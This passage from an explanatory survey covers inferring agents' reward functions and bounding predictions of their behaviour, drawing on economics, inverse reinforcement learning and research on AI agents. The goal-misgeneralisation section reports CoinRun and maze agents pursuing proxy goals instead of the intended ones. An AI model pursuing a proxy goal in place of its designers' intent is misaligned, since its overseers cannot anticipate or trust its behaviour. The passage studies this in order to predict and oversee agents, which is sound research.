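Both normalisations predict the effect of the grant correctly. With the percentage subsidy, an observer who sets the scrap value to zero gets the direction wrong, because 10% of −0.5 is a small tax on entry. An observer who sets the fixed cost to zero takes the subsidy to be 11.35, more than the real cost of entering. This observer predicts that the firm will almost never stay when demand is medium, because it seems to gain so much from entering and selling up.

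In this example, the predictions stayed correct when the transition probabilities changed only for demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues made all three levels of demand equally likely in every period, and both normalisations correctly predicted that a firm outside the market would enter 87% of the time. The firm can't influence demand, and the observer already knew how profits depend on it. The unknown amounts depend only on whether the firm is in the market, and the firm's actions still affected that in the same way.

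The problem also arises with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues modelled how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. One version of their model set certain costs of not planting to zero, and the other used land prices to estimate them. Both versions predicted the same increase in cropland from a lasting rise in crop returns. But for a policy resembling a tax on fertiliser, the first version predicted more cropland and the second predicted less. Researchers who want to avoid such assumptions can compute bounds on a policy's effect, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026).

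### When the predictions nearly agree

An observer may not need the feasible reward functions to give exactly the same predictions. Suppose the roadworks turn the driver back on only 10% of trips. The driver then sets out 83% of the time under the reward function with V(town) = 10, and 85% of the time under the one with V(town) = 5. This difference is small compared with the difference when the road is always closed, where the figures are 50% and 71%.

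Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that receive a bonus for randomness. They take an inferred reward function, compute the best policy for it in the target environment, and bound that policy's regret there, counting the bonuses for randomness. The regret is at most

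(2/η) × max( 2ε/σ, D² sin² θ )

Here ε measures how far the observed agent falls short of the optimum under the inferred reward function, and D is the largest distance between any two reward functions under consideration. In each of the two environments, the changes that count as potential shaping form a subspace of the space of all reward functions. The angle θ is the largest angle between these two subspaces, and it is small when the environments have similar transition probabilities. The positive numbers η and σ depend on the environment and on the weight given to randomness.

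This justifies using the inferred reward function in an environment that differs only slightly from the old one, though it doesn't directly limit the log-loss of a forecast.

To predict behaviour in a target environment that may be very different, the observer needs data from at least two environments. If the observer knows the policies exactly, even a slight difference between these environments is enough, provided it meets the condition on the number of independent equations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that meeting this condition isn't enough with finite data. Their example has two states, and a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 gets a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect. In the second, their only effect is that one action, taken in the bad state, makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there.

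The observer might infer the opposite reward function, which gives −1 in the good state. If the action adds one percentage point to the chance of staying in the bad state, the true reward function predicts that the agent takes it 49.8% of the time, and the opposite one predicts 50.2%. The observer would need to see tens of thousands of choices to tell the two apart. But in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, the true reward function predicts that it stays 66% of the time, and the opposite one predicts 36%.

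Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two observed environments are. The subspaces for the two environments always share one direction, adding a constant to all rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. If φ is the next smallest, the regret in any target environment is at most

ε / ( η σ sin²(φ/2) )

Halving a small φ roughly quadruples this bound. In experiments on a grid with wind, one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made φ larger, and the inferred reward functions then worked better under a south wind that neither agent had faced. For soft-optimal agents, however, the bound is useful only if the inferred reward function fits almost perfectly, because the factor multiplying ε grows exponentially as γ approaches 1 or as the choices become less random. *Inferring Transferable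 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about choosing what to observe, uses the same kind of worst-case loss.

### An AI agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. We still have to infer what the trained agent is pursuing, because it may behave as if it had a different reward function that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

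*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same actions in every level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

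"Reach the wall" would explain this too. To separate it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going each time, which is consistent with "go right". Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Those estimates fitted "reach the wall", so they would have misled an observer about what the agent would do.

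More varied training made the failure less common. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also went for the coin when it kept learning in the test levels, without any information about rewards there.

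*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test for comparing a true goal with a rival one. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such levels can never penalise an agent for pursuing the rival goal perfectly. If only a few levels are distinguishing, the average penalty is so small that a nearly optimal agent may still have the wrong goal.

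Their experiments show that 2% is not always enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner, standard training produced agents that headed for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the rival goal was to reach a dish, 1% was enough. Training that concentrated on the levels where the agent lost the most reward needed fewer distinguishing levels, and 1% was then enough in the first maze too.

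An observer who knows an agent's training procedure has evidence beyond the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, or that offer more frequent rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training. It covers agents from over 100 training procedures, in more than 250 such environments each.

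## Computing the range of actions the agent might take

If the feasible reward functions lead to different predictions for the target environment, the most cautious observer reports all of them. In the fruit example, the agent's choice from {apple, cherry} depends on the sign of a − c, so we need the smallest and largest values that a − c takes in the feasible set.

After the first choice we know only that a ≥ b. The triples (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both satisfy this, so a − c can be anything from −1 to 1, exactly as before we had watched the agent at all. The second choice adds a ≥ c/2, which gives

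a − c ≥ c/2 − c = −c/2 ≥ −1/2

The triple (0.5, 0, 1) reaches this lower limit, and (1, 0, 0) reaches the upper one. Any weighted average of two feasible triples is also feasible, so every value in between is possible and the range is [−0.5, 1]. It contains positive and negative numbers, so we can't rule out either fruit. We can't treat the share of the range above zero, two thirds, as the probability that the agent picks the apple, because that probability depends on how likely each feasible triple is.

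An observation can shrink the feasible set a lot without narrowing the range. The first choice removed half of the cube of possible triples but left the range of a − c unchanged. The set would shrink again if the agent also told us it likes a banana at least as much as the coin toss for a cherry. But (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0, 0) would both remain, so the range would still be [−0.5, 1].

The range also depends on how much the new choice resembles the old ones. Suppose the agent can have an apple for certain or a cherry with probability q. At q = 0.5, this is the choice we have already watched the agent make, and the difference a − qc lies in [0, 1]. The range widens to [−0.1, 1] at q = 0.6 and to [−0.5, 1] at q = 1.

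Economists have long computed such ranges for shoppers who face new prices. They start from revealed preference, the principle that a shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable likes the first at least as much. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for preferences. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, added estimates of how spending changes with income and obtained the tightest possible bounds on responses to price changes. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, let every shopper have different preferences. They divide the population into finitely many types according to what each would buy at each set of prices, then use linear programming to find the lowest and highest demand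 that any mix of types fitting the data could produce. Suppose 70% of people would take an apple over a banana, and 60% a banana over a cherry. At least 30% must do both, so if preferences are consistent and nobody is indifferent, at least 30% would take an apple over a cherry. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, use bounds on demand to choose a price by a worst-case rule.

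### A range of probabilities

For an agent that chooses noisily, the observer wants a range of probabilities. Take the driver whose road into town is closed, so that the day ends with the drive. If staying in has reward 0, setting out is worth

9 − 0.9 × V(town)

and the observed behaviour is compatible with any value of V(town). The probability that the driver sets out could therefore be anything between 0 and 1.

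Even mild assumptions narrow the range. If we assume that driving for its own sake is no better than staying in, V(town) is at least 10, and the driver sets out at most 50% of the time. If we also assume that a film is worth no more than 15, V(town) is at most 15, and the driver sets out at least 29% of the time. Neither assumption determines the reward function, but together they limit the range to between 29% and 50%.

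In 2026, Kalouptsidi and colleagues published a general method for this calculation in dynamic discrete choice models. Instead of setting some rewards to zero and computing one prediction, the observer states only the restrictions that seem safe and computes every prediction that remains. In the notation for soft-optimal agents, let π be the observed policy, r′ the reward function after the planned change, and π′ the policy in the target environment. A policy π′ is possible if some reward function r meets three conditions:

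1. It explains the observed behaviour: r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] for some V.
2. It satisfies the extra restrictions, such as that a certain cost is not negative.
3. It leads to π′ after the change: r′(s, a) = λ log π′(a | s) + W(s) − γ E′[W(s′)] for some W.

The restrictions are linear, so the reward functions that meet the first two conditions form a convex set. Each of them leads to exactly one policy in the target environment, and a small change in the reward function changes that policy only slightly, so the possible policies form a connected set. The possible values of any single number that varies continuously with the policy and the rewards, such as the probability of one action, therefore form an interval. If the restrictions keep the rewards within finite limits, the interval includes its endpoints.

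The observer finds the endpoints by minimising and maximising the number of interest subject to the three conditions. Standard software can solve both problems even for large models. Rust's model of bus engines, with 90 states and two actions, has 270 unknowns in this form: 180 rewards and 90 new choice probabilities.

Computing a separate interval for each state can overstate the uncertainty. If the set of possible policies is thin and curved, the intervals will include combinations of action probabilities that no feasible reward function produces.

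Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show how to calculate the dimension of this set, which is the number of directions in which the predicted policy can vary. If the dimension is zero, the data determine the prediction exactly. An equality constraint, such as requiring a cost to be the same in two states, can lower the dimension, while an inequality can only cut pieces off the set. If the planned change leaves the transition probabilities and at least one action's rewards alone, the dimension can't exceed the number of rewards it alters. Such a change to three rewards leaves at most three dimensions, even in a model with 100 unknown values V(s).

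### How far assumptions narrow the effect of a subsidy

Kalouptsidi and colleagues try the method on another simulated firm that can enter and leave a market. Demand is low or high, and has a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. A firm in the market earns 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high, and pays a fixed cost of 0.5. Entering costs 5, and a firm that leaves receives a scrap value of 4.5. The discount factor is 0.9. As before, the observer knows everything except the entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value, any of which might vary with demand. The government then offers to pay 20% of the entry cost.

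The researchers first assume that a firm outside the market earns nothing and that the entry and fixed costs are not negative. They then assume that the firm's profit is at least as high when demand is high as when it is low, and that entering costs at least one period's profit but pays off on average for a firm that stays for ever. Finally, they assume that the scrap value is the same at both levels of demand. The table shows the range of the subsidy's long-run effect as each set of assumptions is added.

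| Change in | True effect | Costs not negative | Entry also costly but worthwhile | Scrap value also constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in the market | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumers' gain from the market | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
| Value of the firm | 0.951 | 0 to 1.823 | 0.449 to 1.823 | 0.639 to 1.823 |

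The subsidy reduces the time that the firm spends in the market. It encourages entry, but it also makes leaving less costly because coming back is cheaper. Even under the mildest assumptions, the observer can conclude that the firm will not be in the market more often than before. The effect could still be zero, because the entry cost could be zero and the 20% subsidy would then be worth nothing. If the observer assumes that entering costs at least one period's profit, the direction of every effect in the table is certain.

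Assuming a constant scrap value reduces the set of possible policies from two dimensions to one, but it narrows these ranges only a little because most of the reward functions it excludes did not produce the extreme effects.

The assumptions can also show that a normalisation is wrong. The firm's behaviour implies that the entry cost exceeds the scrap value by 0.5. If we set the scrap value to zero, the entry cost is 0.5 and the fixed cost rises to 0.95. A firm would then make a profit of at least 1.05 in its first period, more than twice what it paid to enter. An observer who believes that entering costs at least one period's profit must therefore reject a scrap value of zero.

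### Ranking three export subsidies

With real data, the method can show which assumption a published conclusion depends on. In 2007, Das, Roberts and Tybout compared ways of supporting Colombian exporters. They set the scrap value to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs don't vary with exchange rates or demand. They concluded that subsidising export revenue produced the most extra revenue per peso, followed by subsidising exporters' fixed costs and then subsidising firms to start exporting.

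Kalouptsidi and colleagues repeated the analysis for 64 knitwear producers observed from 1981 to 1991, with the same three groups of assumptions as for the simulated firm. The table shows the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy.

| Subsidy | Costs not negative | Entry also costly but worthwhile | Scrap value also constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
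| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because it adds known amounts to the firms' rewards. The other two subsidies pay a share of costs that nobody has measured, so the firms' response and the government's spending are both uncertain.

The first two groups of assumptions are enough to rank the revenue subsidy first. Ranking the other two also requires assuming that scrap values don't vary with exchange rates and demand. Without this assumption, scrap values could be higher when export revenues were low. Firms with little to export would then enter and leave repeatedly, while those with high revenues would stay, and an entry subsidy would bring in more revenue for its cost.

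Overlapping ranges alone don't prove that the ranking of two subsidies could reverse, because the same reward function has to produce both results. In the fruit example, a and b can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, yet a is never below b. To compare two policies, an observer should compute the range of the difference between their results.

These ranges also assume that the estimated choice probabilities are exact. To allow for the small sample, Kalouptsidi and colleagues recomputed the results on many subsets of the firms. With all the assumptions in place, the 90% confidence interval runs from 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and from 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy. The estimates clearly rank one subsidy above the other, but that ranking is quite uncertain given the small sample.

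### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far, the observer has known what the agent expects each action to lead to, and has had to infer what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the opposite case, where the observer can see the outcome an AI system is trying to achieve but doesn't know what the system believes causes it. Two agents with the same goal may react differently to the same change because they expect different consequences.

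Bellot and colleagues represent these beliefs with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. To work out the effect of fixing a variable at a certain value, the agent replaces the equation for that variable with that value and keeps the other equations. The model has to reproduce the agent's decisions, but it need not resemble anything inside the agent.

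The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that for every decision, its model gives the observed variables the same joint probabilities they actually have after that decision. An agent that has learned by trial and error might come close to this. A grounded agent is right about what its decisions do in the environment where it learned, but the observer can't infer from this what the agent expects when somebody changes the environment.

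The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the difference between the outcomes the agent expects from them in the target environment:

Δ(d, d*) = E[Y | d] − E[Y | d*]

Here Y is the outcome the agent wants to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both averages come from the agent's own model. Like a − c, the gap lies between −1 and 1, and the agent prefers d if the gap is positive. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all decisions except one. If we offered our agent all three fruits, it would be weakly predictable, leaving ties aside, because we could exclude the banana but not predict whether it would choose the apple or the cherry.

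### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues illustrate these definitions with an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and Z, the patient's blood pressure, is also either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell them apart and sees only how often each combination of Z and Y occurs under each treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system prefers treatment 1 in this environment.

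Now the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table describes two models that agree on everything the observer has seen.

| Type | Z without the drug | Recovers without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | with treatment 1 only | with treatment 1 only | with treatment 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | with treatment 1 only | with neither | with treatment 0 only |
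| 3 | 0 | with treatment 0 only | with treatment 1 only | with treatment 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | with both | with both | with both |
| 5 | 0 | with neither | with treatment 1 only | with treatment 0 only |

The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure was already 1. The data contain no case with Z = 1 for the other three types, so the models can differ on them. In model A, treatment 1 cures 80% of the patients who take the drug and treatment 0 cures 20%, a gap of 0.6 in favour of treatment 1. In model B, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%, so the gap is −0.4. A system that believes model A therefore keeps giving treatment 1, while one that believes model B switches to treatment 0.

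The gap in favour of treatment 1 is lowest when types 2, 3 and 5 recover with treatment 0 only. This happens in model B, where the gap is −0.4. The gap is highest when all three types recover with treatment 1 only. Treatment 0 then cures 20% and treatment 1 cures everybody, so the gap is 0.8. The gap can therefore lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't exclude either treatment.

### The condition for excluding a decision

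The general rule works in the same way. Suppose somebody fixes Z at the value z, and the agent knows some further facts c about the case before it decides. For each decision, let p be the share of cases in which Z = z when the agent takes it, u the share in which the facts c hold as well, and m the average outcome in those cases. After the change, the agent could expect the decision to bring an average outcome of at least

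(m × u) / (u + 1 − p)

and at most

(m × u + 1 − p) / (u + 1 − p)

The observer can estimate p, u and m from the original environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can exclude decision d* exactly when the least the agent could expect from some other decision d is more than the most it could expect from d*. If the agent knows nothing about the case in advance, u equals p and both denominators equal 1. For the two treatments p is 0.4, and subtracting the most for one treatment from the least for the other gives

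0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either decision. A cleverer analysis of the same data wouldn't help, because whenever the condition fails, there are two models that fit the data but lead to different decisions.

The formula also shows how common the value z has to be in the original data. Suppose that the decision doesn't affect Z, so that p is the same for every decision, and that the agent again has no further facts. The observer can then exclude d* if, among the cases with Z = z, the average outcome under d exceeds the average under d* by more than

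(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.9, a difference of just over 0.11 is enough. With p = 0.4, as in the medical example, the difference would have to exceed 1.5. Y lies between 0 and 1, so no pattern of recoveries could have made that system predictable. Observing the agent in several environments can help, because the observer can use the best bound from any of them.

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how its environment changed. If it learns only that something about Z is different, it could interpret that information in any way. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the data, so the observer can't rule anything out.

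Knowing something about the new environment restores part of the information. Suppose the medical system moves to an older population, and both the system and the observer know that Z = 1 for 90% of patients instead of 40%, but not why. For patients with Z = 1, the lower bounds are then about −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. In this case Bellot and colleagues have proved only that the true range is no wider than the bounds allow, so the system may be more predictable than the bounds imply.

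### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems have imperfect beliefs, so Bellot and colleagues also consider approximate grounding, in which the probabilities in the agent's model may differ from the true ones. They allow a total variation distance of 0.1, meaning that the model's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1. The lower bounds in the medical example then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found the new bounds by drawing nearby probabilities at random, which can miss the worst case. If we shift the probabilities in the least favourable direction, we get −0.6 and −0.9.

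The agent may also pursue a proxy, an objective that resembles Y but isn't the same. Suppose that whenever the patient recovers by the observer's measure, there is at least a 90% chance that the patient has also recovered by the agent's. The bounds are then

0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82

If we replace 90% with zero, both bounds become −1 and the data are useless. Even 100% wouldn't restore the original −0.4, because the assumption covers only patients who recover by the observer's measure, and the agent might count some of the others as successes too.

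A third relaxation covers agents that notice only differences above a certain size. The observer can then exclude a decision only if a single alternative is better by more than that amount in every model.

Other assumptions narrow the range. Suppose the observer knows that the agent believes no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. The agent will then expect patients whose blood pressure the drug has fixed at 1 to recover as often as patients who had that blood pressure anyway. All patients in the second group recover with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0, so the gap is 0.5 and the agent chooses treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption also tightens the bounds, namely that hidden factors don't bias the agent's estimates once it accounts for a further variable.

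The bounds mainly assume that the agent acts on one consistent causal model, that this model matches the data, and that the observer can measure what the agent wants. If we drop the link between the agent's objective and the measured outcome, the bounds no longer restrict what the agent might do. The mathematics also assumes unlimited data, at least some observations of every decision, and an environment without feedback loops. Bellot and colleagues add that an agent trained never to take certain harmful actions may not simply maximise an expected outcome. We could ask a language model what it would do, but its answer might not match its behaviour.

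The same approach gives bounds on what the agent believes about harm. Treatment 1 harms a patient who would have recovered with treatment 0 but doesn't recover with treatment 1. The system's behaviour and its results imply that it expects this to happen to somewhere between 0% and 40% of patients. The bounds on beliefs about fairness can be less informative. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person's expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The range for the difference the agent believes exists between these outcomes always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never show by this definition that an agent intends to be unfair, or that it comes close to being fair.

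### What a wide range is still good for

An observer worried about one dangerous action does not need to predict exactly what the agent will do. Weak predictability is enough if the observer can exclude that action. For the same reason, an observer can sometimes tell whether a subsidy's effect is positive or negative even when the range of possible effects is wide.

The endpoints also show how much we would have to change the options to make the choice certain. On the menu {apple, cherry}, a − c is never below −0.5. If we add something worth more than 0.5 to the apple, such as a known payment, the agent will take the apple whichever feasible triple is true. To be sure the agent takes the cherry, we would have to add more than 1 to the cherry.

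A wide range can also help an observer decide what to find out next. Records of what Colombian firms recovered when they stopped exporting would give direct evidence of how the two cost subsidies rank. In the medical example, a trial of both treatments on patients taking the second drug would show the treatments' true effects, but it would help predict what the system does only if the system also learned the results.

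The range includes every model or reward function that fits the data, however strange. To reach −0.4 in the medical example, the system has to believe that the second drug makes treatment 0 work and treatment 1 fail for every patient whose blood pressure it changes. An observer who finds this far-fetched can rule it out by assumption or give it a low probability, but the data alone provide no reason to do either. If someone has to pick a fruit for the agent immediately, the endpoints limit the loss from a mistake. Wrongly picking the apple loses at most 0.5, and wrongly picking the cherry loses at most 1.

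## Choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error

An observer who has to give a single answer rather than a range can work out the largest error each possible answer could have under any feasible reward function, then give the answer for which this worst-case error is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli propose this robust choice as the alternative to picking a feasible reward function arbitrarily. It doesn't require assigning probabilities to the reward functions, but the observer has to state exactly what the answer is for, because an answer that is safe for one purpose may be risky for another.

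### What the observer knows and what the answer is for

Lazzati and Metelli describe each problem by its feedback and its application. Feedback is any information that restricts the true reward function to some set, such as a record of optimal behaviour or a statement that one action is worth 80% of a certain course of events. They also introduce a kind of feedback in which the agent judges other agents. For example, we could show our driver videos of two strangers driving and ask who drives better. The feasible set F is again the intersection of all these sets.

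An application consists of a set of possible answers and a loss L(r, x), which is the error of answer x if r is the true reward function. For the strength of a preference the loss is the absolute error, and for a policy it is regret. The robust choice is the answer x that minimises

max L(r, x), with the maximum taken over all r in F

The true reward function belongs to F, so the loss can't exceed this maximum. Its smallest possible value,

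I = min max L(r, x), with the minimum taken over all answers x

is the loss that the observer may still suffer after choosing as well as possible. Lazzati and Metelli call I the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. The same feedback can be perfectly informative for one application and not for another. In the fruit example, always taking the apple from {apple, banana} has no regret, so I = 0. But if we have to estimate a − b, which could be anything from 0 to 1, I = 0.5.

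Skalse and colleagues count data as sufficient only if every feasible reward function leads to the same result, which corresponds to I = 0. The data fail this test if even one feasible reward function leads to a different result, even when the difference hardly matters. For example, there may be only two feasible reward functions, with the first action worth 1 under one and 0.9 under the other, and the second action worth 0 and 1 respectively. The best action depends on which reward function is correct, but an observer who always takes the first action loses at most 0.1.

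If I is too large for the purpose, the observer can collect more feedback or make a stronger assumption. For example, assuming the agent is a perfect optimiser, rather than a nearly perfect one, shrinks the feasible set and can lower I. However, the lower figure is a guarantee only if the assumption is true.

### Why the best single number is the midpoint

Suppose the observer has to estimate a number that could lie anywhere from m to M. If the answer is x, the error is largest when the truth is at one of the two ends, so

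worst-case error = max( x − m, M − x )

Raising x increases the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which gives

x = (m + M)/2, with worst-case error (M − m)/2

The midpoint of the range has the smallest worst-case error, which is half the range's width. Any other answer increases the worst-case error by that answer's distance from the midpoint.

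In the fruit example, the first choice left a − c anywhere between −1 and 1, so the robust estimate was 0 ± 1. The second choice narrowed the range to [−0.5, 1], so the estimate became 0.25 ± 0.75. An observer who picked the feasible triple (1, 0, 0) and treated it as the truth would answer 1, and could be wrong by 1.5. We can't say that the agent prefers the apple, even though 0.25 is positive, because the possible error is larger than the estimate.

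The midpoint depends only on the two most extreme feasible reward functions, here (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Both belong to agents that think bananas are worthless. An observer who finds such agents implausible may object that they shouldn't determine the answer. Lazzati and Metelli reply that they know only which reward functions are possible, not how probable each one is. We can still add firm knowledge as a constraint. If we are sure that a cherry is worth at most 0.8, the range shrinks to [−0.4, 1] and the estimate becomes 0.3 ± 0.7. An observer who has probabilities can instead average over the feasible set, which is the main alternative to the worst-case rule.

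### Estimating the midpoint from data

In a task with many states, the observer has to estimate the two ends of the range from data. Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning) is Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for estimating how strongly an agent prefers one policy, π₁, to another, π₂. It covers tasks that last a fixed number of steps H, with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1.

The algorithm relies on visit frequencies. Let d(s, a, h) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s at step h. The expected return of the policy is the sum of d(s, a, h) × r(s, a, h) over all states, actions and steps. The difference between two policies' returns is therefore a linear function of the rewards, just as a − c is. Rob-ReL then works as follows:

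1. Estimate the visit frequencies of π₁, π₂ and every policy in the feedback, by counting how often each action occurs in each state at each step of the recorded runs.
2. Explore the environments in which agents demonstrated their behaviour, and estimate the transition probabilities there.
3. Find the smallest difference m between the returns of π₁ and π₂ under any reward function that fits the feedback.
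4. Find the largest difference M in the same way.
5. Report the midpoint (m + M)/2 and the guarantee (M − m)/2.

The second step is needed because a demonstration restricts the rewards only relative to what else the agent could have done. Rob-ReL assumes that a demonstrated policy's return is within a known amount t of the best attainable. Testing a candidate reward function against a demonstration therefore requires computing that best return, which depends on the transition probabilities. Testing it against a comparison between two policies or two runs requires only their visit frequencies.

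The third and fourth steps are convex problems, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Each comparison gives a linear inequality. Each demonstration gives the condition that the best attainable return exceeds the demonstrated return by at most t. The best attainable return is a convex function of the rewards because it is the maximum of many linear functions. So if two reward functions meet all the conditions, every weighted average of them does too. Rob-ReL starts with all rewards at zero. In each round, it adjusts the rewards slightly to improve the objective and reduce any violations, then slightly increases the penalty on the conditions that the current rewards violate. At the end, it averages the reward functions from all rounds.

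Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the reported midpoint is at most I + ε and the reported guarantee is within ε of I. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of recorded runs needed for each policy is at most of the order

(S A H⁵ / (ε² ξ²)) × log(1/δ)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Exploration may take more runs, because the corresponding bound has S + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ). Halving ε multiplies both bounds by four. Recording more runs of the same policies reduces only ε. To lower I, the observer needs additional feedback that narrows the range, such as another comparison or demonstration.

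The theorem requires some reward function that satisfies every condition by a margin of at least ξ. This rules out demonstrations with t = 0, because no policy can do better than the best one. An observer who believes the agent is a perfect optimiser must therefore either allow it a small shortfall or enter its choices as comparisons. The two choices in the fruit example work as comparisons, since the triple (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) passes both tests easily.

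The observer can also use m and M to check an answer from any other method, because the worst-case error of an answer x is max(x − m, M − x).

### A drive past balls, squares and triangles

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the algorithm on a simulated road with three lanes. Each place on the road holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, and a drive lasts five steps. A driver called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The observer doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. An attempt to move left succeeds 60% of the time, and an attempt to move right 70%. The true expected return is 0.39 higher for always steering right.

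The observer has six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual drives. After 1,200 rounds, which took a few seconds on a laptop, Rob-ReL gave these results:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest feasible difference | −0.62 |
| Largest feasible difference | 1.02 |
| Robust estimate | 0.2 |
| Guaranteed maximum error | 0.82 |
| True difference | 0.39 |
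| Actual error | 0.19 |
| Largest possible error of an arbitrarily chosen feasible reward function | 1.64 |

The robust estimate halves the largest possible error, which is 1.64 for an arbitrary choice. An arbitrary choice is wrong by that much only if the observer picks the reward function at one end of the range and the true one is at the other. With Alice's actual values, an arbitrary choice could have been exactly right or wrong by up to 1.01. Because the range includes zero, the observer still can't tell from the robust estimate which policy Alice prefers.

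The experiment is small, with only three values unknown to the observer. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment tested the optimisation but not the estimation from data. They checked the optimisation by searching a grid of feasible reward functions, which gave similar results.

### A robust reward function may fit none of the observations

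Sometimes the observer wants to output a reward function, for example because nobody has decided how to use it yet. The robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the point whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. *On a Gradient Approach to Chebyshev Center Problems* (2026) gives the example of locating a sensor from the signals of several beacons. Each signal limits the sensor to a region, so the sensor must be where all the regions overlap. The Chebyshev centre of the overlap is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error.

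It may seem obvious that this centre should belong to the feasible set, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it need not. One of their examples has three unknown rewards, and the feasible set consists of all weighted averages of

(1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1)

Suppose the loss is the largest error in any of the three rewards. Each reward on its own can be anything from −1 to 1, so the best estimate for each is 0, and the centre is (0, 0, 0). But the three rewards add up to at least 1 in every feasible reward function, so the centre isn't a feasible reward function.

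The same thing can happen when somebody will use the reward function to choose an action. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the feasible set consists of two reward functions and all their weighted averages:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

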